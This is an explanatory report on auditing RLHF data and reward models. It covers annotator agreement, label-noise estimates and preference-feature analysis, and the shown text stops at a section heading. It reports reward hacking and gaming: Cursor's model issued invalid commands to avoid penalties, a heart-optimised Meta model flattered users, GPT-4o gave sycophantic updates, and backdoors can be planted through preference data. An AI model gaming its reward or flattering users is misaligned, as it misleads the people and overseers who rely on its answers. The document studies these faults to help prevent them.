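# Auditing, red teaming and rollback planning for models trained on human feedback

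## How training on human feedback works and where it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to give answers scores that predict those choices, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The technique took its modern form in 2017, in experiments where people compared clips of software agents playing Atari games, and it became widely known when OpenAI credited it for the behaviour of ChatGPT. It is now one stage of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text from the web.

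Training on human feedback is attractive because most people can recognise the better of two answers much more easily than they can write a rule for good answers. But because it relies on these judgements, it trains the model to maximise predicted approval, and an answer can win approval without being accurate or serving the user's interests. Developers guard against this in three main ways: they audit the data, the reward and the model; they deliberately attack the model, which is called red teaming; and they keep earlier versions ready to restore.

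### One prompt, from label to release

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Developers therefore start with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers until it replies in the form of a conversation. From here on, "the policy" means the model in training.

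In another of Lambert's prompts, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The policy produces two answers. Answer A is warm and suggests one practice run and then some rest. Answer B is curt and amounts to "practise, sleep, stop overthinking". An annotator, a person whose job is to compare answers, marks A as better. The two answers and the label make one preference pair.

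Many such pairs go into training the reward model, usually a language model with an added output layer that gives one number per answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, e is about 2.718, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A would win 73 out of 100 comparisons.

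Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A one point higher than B, this loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. The unexpected label also changes the scores more. This matters for auditing because a mistaken label on an easy pair does more harm than a correct label on the same pair does good. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

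Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E(r(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π generates, r(x, y) is its score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The starting model is π₀. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of π₀: for one prompt, it is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that π generates, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β, which the developer chooses, sets the price of moving.

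To see what β does, imagine that A and B are the only possible answers and that the starting model gives each of them half the time.

| Share of answer A after training | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.93 |

At β = 1, the best policy gives answer A 73% of the time, exactly as often as annotators would choose it. At β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time. A weak penalty turns a preference of roughly three to one into almost always giving the same answer, and it would amplify a modest, unintended bias in the labels in the same way. Removing the penalty is worse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early experiments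 without it, models often ended up producing nonsense that scored well.

After a model is released, users react to its responses by pressing a thumbs-up, adding a heart, complaining in the next message or keeping the code it wrote. Developers collect these reactions and use some of them in the next round of training.

### Many signals, many rounds

Production training is more complicated than that single pass. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, was trained on roughly 10,000 instruction examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Lambert contrasts it with Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and a final stage on tasks with checkable answers. By 2026, leading models go through many rounds of this kind. Some recipes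 also skip the reward model and update the policy directly from preference pairs, so auditors have no reward model to examine.

The reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company tries to capture: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written behaviour guidelines, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their weights shape the result. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each involved new post-training, and engineers often tested many small changes separately before combining them into one model. A change that looks harmless alone can behave differently when combined with others.

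Some feedback comes from other models. A developer can prompt a language model to grade answers against written rules, which is far cheaper than paying people. These grades do not always match human judgement. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with the machine feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time.

Meta has published unusually exact figures on what happens when users' reactions are added to the reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a response. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the researchers built a set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. They trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety; the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or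 0.3.

In an A/B test, which serves different versions to randomly chosen users, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger. The helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions. The weight on safety was unchanged, but its share of the total dropped from 30% to 23% in the most aggressive version. Adding a signal reduces the relative weight of the others, so auditors of a new reward should also check its effect on the existing ones.

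The rounds can also come very fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' responses to the version they are using. A cycle of collecting reactions, updating the weights, running the test suites and deploying takes about five hours. That leaves too little time to audit each version carefully by hand, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

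### Where the faults enter

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. Someone looking for a fault can check these in the same order, then check release and use.

Labels are unreliable. In three early projects, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. This is partly because annotators get careless, since the work is tiring and companies often pay by the example. The task is also difficult. In one study of summaries, evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors. Annotators also disagree about what a good answer is, and the usual training procedure treats this disagreement as noise, so the model learns the majority's preference.

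Annotators can label consistently and still reward the wrong thing. They may favour an answer that sounds confident over a correct one, or an evasive answer over a useful one, and high agreement then only means that they share the bias. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand using human judgements of flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because that looked like grasping on the screen.

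Asking evaluators only which of two answers is better also loses information about how much better it is. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of answer that evaluators always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and mistakenly at 0 in the other 60%. The second kind is worth at least 4 on average, but it loses most comparisons with the first.

Someone may also tamper with the data. An annotator who prefers harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the phrase triggers. In 2023 it was unclear how practical this was against preference data, although a similar attack on instruction tuning had worked with very few examples. Feedback from the public is more exposed to tampering than feedback from hired annotators. Han and colleagues, who report that users' reactions are sometimes adversarial, left such examples in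 the training set and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

A reward model can fit every label and still learn to reward an accidental feature of the preferred answers. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions gave low scores to some justified refusals because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely helped.

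Rewards can also fail because of how the training pipeline handles examples, even when every label is correct. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model had issued an invalid command to a tool. Because discarded examples were never penalized, the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

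Reward models are also hard to test. The usual method is to train a policy on the reward model and have people judge the output, but then human approval is both the training signal and the test. If annotators approve confident but wrong answers when producing the training data, they will probably approve them in the test too.

Over-optimisation is training a model past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. Training harder on an imperfect reward is enough to cause it, without any new mistake. When Meta's model was trained strongly to earn heart reactions, it began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

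Unwanted generalisation is harder to anticipate, because the behaviour appears where no one rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which the company trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, and the reward for this personality happened to give higher scores to metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions of these creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instruction. Some of the model's outputs then became example answers for later training, and GPT‑5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Goblins are harmless and easy to find with a keyword search, but a subtler habit, such as a slight reluctance to correct the user,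 could spread in the same way without a keyword search finding it.

Finally, some faults appear only once a model is in use. Real users have longer conversations than any test set contains, and they bring other topics and more personal problems. They also often give feedback right away, before slower harms appear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes an update that flattered users to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company withdrew the update within days of its release in April 2025. Cursor's model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The company noticed because it was monitoring how often the model made edits.

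### What the three controls yield

An audit is a systematic examination of data, reward or model against stated questions, with a recorded result. For example, when OpenAI compared training outputs with and without creature words, the Nerdy reward tended to score the goblin versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets, so the engineers knew what to remove. But an audit covers only the questions on its list. OpenAI's first check of verbal tics included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them and asked for the words to be included.

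Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make the model behave badly. A single example proves that a failure is possible, however good the model's average scores are, but it does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the problem. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist unless we know how hard and how cleverly the team tried.

Rollback returns training or a live service to an earlier, known version. It works even when nobody yet understands the fault, but it also brings back the old version's faults, and whatever spoiled the new version may remain in the data. OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT‑5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to limit the behavior in that model with a written instruction in its coding product. Restoring older weights would not have cleaned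 the example answers either.

In July 2023, Casper and colleagues listed what companies using RLHF should disclose to the public or to auditors. The list covers how annotators are selected and trained, how examples are chosen, how consistency between raters is checked, how the reward model handles disagreement, and the results of evaluations and red teaming for both the reward model and the policy. It also includes audit reports, expected failure modes, and plans to monitor and correct failures after release. A rollback plan would fit under those plans, though the list does not mention one. Casper and colleagues thought some of RLHF's faults were tractable and others fundamental to the method. For the fundamental ones, they recommended several layers of protection with different weaknesses, but warned that such layers may be hard to find because many of the problems are common to machine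 learning in general.

### The rule of three

Audits and release tests often end with a statement like "we checked n answers and found no failure". There is a simple way to work out how strong that evidence is.

Let p be the true share of answers that fail. The chance that one random answer is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent random answers are all fine is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

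(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If testers sample n answers and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.1%. If each answer came from a different conversation and the service handles 10 million conversations a day, the number of failed conversations could be anywhere from zero to 10,000 a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million clean conversations. If they find a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

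The derivation assumes that whoever checks the answers recognises every failure. If the check catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. That assumption is not pessimistic, since people in the study of summaries missed more than half of the critical errors.

The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations one wants to know about. A red team's prompts are not a random sample of users' conversations, so 3,000 failed attacks do not show that the failure rate among users is below 0.1%, and one successful attack in 3,000 does not estimate that rate either. A fixed test set is a random sample only of the source its makers drew from, which may be last year's traffic.

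Even a random sample can include too few responses from the group that matters. A random sample of 3,000 ChatGPT responses, taken while the Nerdy personality was in service, would have included only about 75 Nerdy ones. If none of those 75 had shown a particular fault, the upper bound on the fault's rate among Nerdy responses would have been 3/75, or 4%.

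## Checking whether the preference labels are reliable

An audit starts with the preference labels because errors in them carry through to every later stage. Auditors usually check a label by comparing it with a second person's label for the same pair, or with the same person's label for that pair on another day. They can rarely compare it with the truth, since for most pairs the only evidence of which answer is better is what people say.

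### Labelling a sample again

Before anyone can check the labels, the developer needs a record of who gave each one, when, and under which version of the instructions. The record should also show which model wrote the answers and which answer appeared first on the screen.

The instructions given to annotators determine what a disagreement between them means. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries, whom the researchers told to follow their own opinion and not a rubric. If two of them disagree, they may have different tastes. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT worked from detailed written instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room, so a disagreement there may mean that someone misread the instructions. Outside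 auditors will often have to ask for this information, since *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for how developers choose annotators and combine their labels, or none at all.

The auditor then divides the labels into groups, for example by topic, language, annotator and week, and samples at random within each group (a stratified random sample). If annotators agree on about 75% of pairs, a sample of 400 pairs estimates that rate to within about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 50 to within about 12. Comparing one topic with another therefore takes a few hundred pairs from each.

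Other annotators label the sample again without seeing the original labels, and the software shuffles which answer appears first. The auditor also mixes two kinds of test item into everyone's normal work. Known-answer items are pairs where one answer is plainly worse, for instance because it contains an arithmetic error. Repeated items are pairs that the same annotator has already labelled. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't just remember their answer. In its example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

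These checks are most useful during labelling. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and says a smaller one costs about $500,000. An auditor who checks the first delivery can still correct the instructions for the rest.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers checked at least 10% of every delivered batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. If they check 100 labels from a batch of 1,000, a batch with 85% agreement overall still passes about one time in ten, and a batch with exactly 90% agreement fails about four times in ten. The 90% threshold is also strict, given that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The *Safe RLHF* researchers did not aim for full agreement, partly because it would have cost too much and partly because it could have added their own biases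 to the data.

### What an agreement rate means

The simplest statistic is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. But two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time. By chance they would both pick the first answer on 25% of pairs and both pick the second on another 25%, so p_e is 0.5 and

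κ = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. If both annotators pick the first answer 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) rises to 0.68, and the same 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22.

Agreement between annotators can be low in real preference datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has 12,000. Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement on a rating scale more heavily than a small one. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs.

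An agreement rate can also be turned into an error rate, under two strong assumptions: every pair has one true label, and annotators make mistakes independently. If each annotator is wrong with probability e, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.75

The solution is e ≈ 0.15, so each annotator gets about 15% of the labels wrong. A majority vote among three such annotators would be wrong about 6% of the time, which is the reason to pay for extra labels.

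The equation has a second solution, e ≈ 0.85. Two people who are each wrong 85% of the time also agree on 75% of pairs, so the agreement rate can't distinguish them from two people who are usually right. Trained annotators could plausibly be wrong this often on a particular kind of pair, although we normally rule out the second solution because such a high error rate seems absurd.

Suppose that on 20% of pairs the worse answer sounds more confident, and every annotator chooses it. On the other 80% they make independent mistakes at the same 15% rate as before. Agreement is now 100% on the first group and 75% on the rest, or 80% overall. Kappa rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the formula gives an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is about 32%. The shared bias has doubled the number of wrong labels while making the data look cleaner. A majority vote would not correct any of the biased labels.

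Training annotators together can raise agreement in the same way. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled the human values expressed in Anthropic's preference data. After several rounds of discussion, they independently labelled the same 200 items and scored 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two people. They had learned to apply one set of categories consistently, but people who had learned the same mistaken rule would score just as well.

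### Did the annotator have an opinion?

Agreement statistics also assume that annotators have a view to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues argue is often not the case. Their argument comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

Preference labels can be placed on a spectrum. Non-attitudes are at one end, where the person has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, are in between, and genuine preferences are at the other end. Some ratings also go wrong because the annotator misread the task. To tell these cases apart, an auditor can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or ask about several items that involve the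 same value. Someone with a genuine preference should answer much the same way each time.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100. The researchers found 136 cases where one person's scores for very similar items differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of these involved the same answer to the same prompt, and people can reasonably give different scores to different answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model. In one of these, a person scored identical exchanges of greetings at 10, 50 and 100.

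The researchers classed 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied on judgement and looked only at inconsistent cases, so the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of these prompts are essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons within these pairs, one person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

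The averages are more reassuring. The average ratings of the two wordings differed by about one point or less for two of the three pairs, but by 15 points for the reactor prompts. So averaging removed most of the individual inconsistency, except where the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators probably flips the majority harm label on about 11% of prompts, not the 18.6% in the paper's most quoted result. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Their appendix reports that labels flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two results together (28 out of 150).

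Their measure of inconsistency also has a problem. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme ought to vary. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about finance 10, whatever it asks for, would look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones.

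The PRISM repeats are better evidence because nothing changed between the ratings. They show that some labels don't reflect an opinion. It is unclear how much this matters for pairwise preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with an obvious difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Li and colleagues treat disagreement among annotators as worth keeping. People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Some of this disagreement was related to annotators' traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and people with more education tended to give lower ones, but traits and the interactions between them explained only about 7% of the variance in ratings.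 Still, safety models predicted a person's ratings better after the researchers adapted them to that person. That would be impossible if the ratings were pure guesswork, although part of the gain may come from learning that some people use higher numbers.

Asking people to label the same items again can show whether the disagreements in a given set of labels are stable. If two people disagree and both give the same answers a week later, they probably hold different views or understand the question differently, and a majority vote would discard one of those views or interpretations. If both keep changing their answers, neither has a stable view to preserve. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it cannot separate these cases.

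When each annotator is consistent but they disagree with one another, the auditor should first ask how they understood the instructions, since "helpful" may mean informative to one person and comforting to another. If they understood the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite them and have the pairs labelled again. If they understood them the same way and still disagree, keeping the individual labels is better than replacing them with the majority label.

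If an annotator often contradicts their own answers or fails known-answer items, the developer can give that person's labels less weight in training, or exclude those labels entirely if the person seems to be guessing. If nearly everyone is inconsistent about one kind of item, such as greetings, it makes more sense to drop those items than to drop the annotators.

Dropping annotators can also change what the data rewards. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only their ratings would make the labels stricter and perhaps cleaner. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

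### Estimates of label noise

Relabelling is expensive, so researchers also estimate label noise with software. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a tool called Cleanlab to five public datasets. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Share flagged |
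|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These are the shares of labels that were flagged, not the shares confirmed to be wrong, because nobody relabelled the flagged samples by hand. Pan and colleagues model the score of each answer separately, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two answers won. A good answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled when scored on its own, which may explain part of that dataset's high figure.

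A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are good either. If every annotator prefers confident answers, a model can easily learn to predict their labels, so the software is unlikely to flag them. The result also depends heavily on which labels are checked. PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest figure in the table, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its preference pairs were close to a coin toss. Pan and colleagues used the dataset's harm-severity ratings, while Liu and colleagues looked at which answer people preferred.

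### When working conditions change the labels

An annotator's judgement may also shift during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together.

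Suppose 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift, and training can amplify it. With the weak KL penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1) and only these two answers to choose from, the best policy would give the comforting one about 77% of the time.

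Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 people each give one label and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators.

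Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for labels that drift over a session or over several weeks, especially after annotators have seen more distressing prompts. Auditors would need to account for changes in topic, model and instructions, which can also affect the labels. No one has yet tested this audit on real preference annotators. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the proposed pilot would examine the answers of publicly available models. Finding that those models are unusually comforting would not show that tired or distressed annotators made them so. Still, the records needed to look for drift are easy to keep, and drift is worth finding whatever its cause.

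### Monitoring and paying annotators

The usual way to monitor annotators is to have an expert check some of their labels, but this works badly when the two responses in a pair are close. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. They calculated that on three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to detect too much guessing, even with an ideal test. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company could not afford to check that many for everyone.

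Their alternative is to have annotators label some items twice and check whether they give the same answer. If 75% of careful people would choose the same answer on each pair, a careful annotator would agree with a careful expert 62.5% of the time, and an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would agree 60% of the time. Distinguishing the two annotators with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes about 4,100 checked labels. If careful people repeat their own answer 95% of the time, the annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would repeat theirs 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated items are enough to tell the difference.

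Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch only severe cases. If the pass mark is 15 matching answers out of 20, an annotator who guesses on every pair would pass about 2% of the time, but one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would pass about 95%.

A self-consistency check can miss unreliable labels, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Known-answer items in which the longer answer is wrong would expose this bias, and reversing the order of the answers would expose an annotator who always picks the one on the left.

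Liu and colleagues also studied how to tie pay to the results. A company can pay a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a threshold, or raise pay in proportion to their measured consistency. Both do worse than a contract based on perfect knowledge of the annotator's effort. In their model, quadrupling the number of checks cuts this shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little less than half under a fixed bonus. They did not test the contracts on working annotators. Paying for self-consistency would also reward people for applying a simple rule consistently, so a company that pays this way also needs items with known answers.

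### Errors that relabelling leaves in place

Repeating items reveals carelessness, and comparing annotators' labels reveals unclear instructions. If the labels are dated, both checks can also reveal drift. Biases that annotators share are much harder to find, particularly when the people who relabel the sample resemble those who first labelled it. OpenAI hired a second group of contractors to test whether InstructGPT also suited people who had produced none of its training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the original contractors did, but they came from the same vendors and may have shared the first group's biases. Relabelling by specialists, such as doctors for medical answers, is a stronger test because they can recognise errors that most annotators miss.

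Even specialists answer only the question they are given. If the instructions ask which answer is more helpful to the user right now, the labels won't show whether the advice would still look good a month later, no matter how many people label the pair.

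## Finding out what the preference data rewards

Annotators can agree with one another, and with themselves a week later, and still produce labels that train a model to do something the developer doesn't want. For example, the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF mark the safer of two answers, even when both are unsafe. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from this dataset, and it judged the chosen answer unsafe in 82.2% of them. They also checked 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 87.2% of those pairs, the rejected answer was safe, because "rejected" often just means less helpful. Across both datasets, only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs had a safe answer chosen over an unsafe one.

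The annotators may have followed their instructions exactly, and the developer would be wrong to assume that a "chosen" response is a safe one. An auditor therefore needs to find out what a model would learn to prefer from these labels. Reading a few hundred pairs helps, but many important patterns show up in averages over thousands of pairs.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. A measurable preference is a difference between the paired answers, such as one using emojis and the other not. An expressed preference is a difference that predicts which answer is labelled as better. If both answers in every pair flatter the user equally, the labels contain no information about flattery, and buying more labels for such pairs won't add any.

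The way a developer generates the answers heavily affects what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment (the five-country dataset described earlier) gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with topics such as abortion. Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting different values, and those answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or thrift.

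The best time for an auditor to make this comparison is before anyone labels a pair, because labels are expensive and the developer can still ask for more varied answers.

### From pairs of answers to named features

The software first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then subtracts one list from the other:

d = e(A) − e(B)

The result, d, records how the two answers differ, but people can't read it. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to rebuild each d from 32 features while using only about four of them per pair. This limit pushes the network towards differences that recur across many pairs. A feature is positive if answer A shows more of the trait it represents and negative if answer B does. For the two answers about tomorrow's presentation, a feature for emotional support would be positive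 because the warm answer was A.

Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the difference between the answers. Another model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. Movva and colleagues kept a description only if these marks correlated with the feature's values at a statistically significant level, after a correction for testing many features. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, which is a fairly weak requirement. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed, and the mean correlation was 0.33. A description is therefore a lead to follow up by reading pairs, as the researchers also advise.

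The last step connects the features to the labels with a logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(a + b × z + c × ℓ)

Here z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the number of words in A minus the number in B, and the regression picks a, b and c to fit the labels. The regression includes length because annotators often favour longer answers. Without the length term, b would also reflect the effect of length for any feature common in long answers. To make b easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that an answer wins when it has the feature minus its chance when the other answer has it, at the same difference in length.

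To check how much the features leave out, Movva and colleagues compared predictions based on the features with those of a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives answer A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Across five datasets, the features had a mean AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for the reward model.

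The features captured, on average, 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, but only 30% for HH-RLHF. An auditor who relied on the list of features for HH-RLHF would miss most of what the reward model had learned.

Some evidence also suggests that the features match people's reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model classified 60.4% of these explanations as matching at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

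### What the labels favour

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit comments and the preference data for Tülu 3. They tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table gives some of the effects.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with this difference |
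|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
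| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

A change of −31 points means that a refusal wins about 35% of the time and the competing answer about 65%. In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request while the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

The labels in HH-RLHF penalise uncertainty, probably because annotators wanted an answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from them never to admit doubt. Annotators also seem to have marked down sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. Someone who asked what to wear to a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand, and someone who wanted to build a website was told to consider its environmental impact. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves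 in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs might still penalise sustainability advice when a user asks for it.

Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not have caused them. The regression controls only for length, so the refusal feature could partly reflect something that goes along with refusals, such as a lecturing tone. But the researchers point out that a model can learn a correlated feature whether or not it was the annotator's reason for choosing, so the auditor still has to deal with it.

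The effects are averages, too. Prose loses heavily to lists in Community Alignment, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer prose.

### Mixing datasets that disagree

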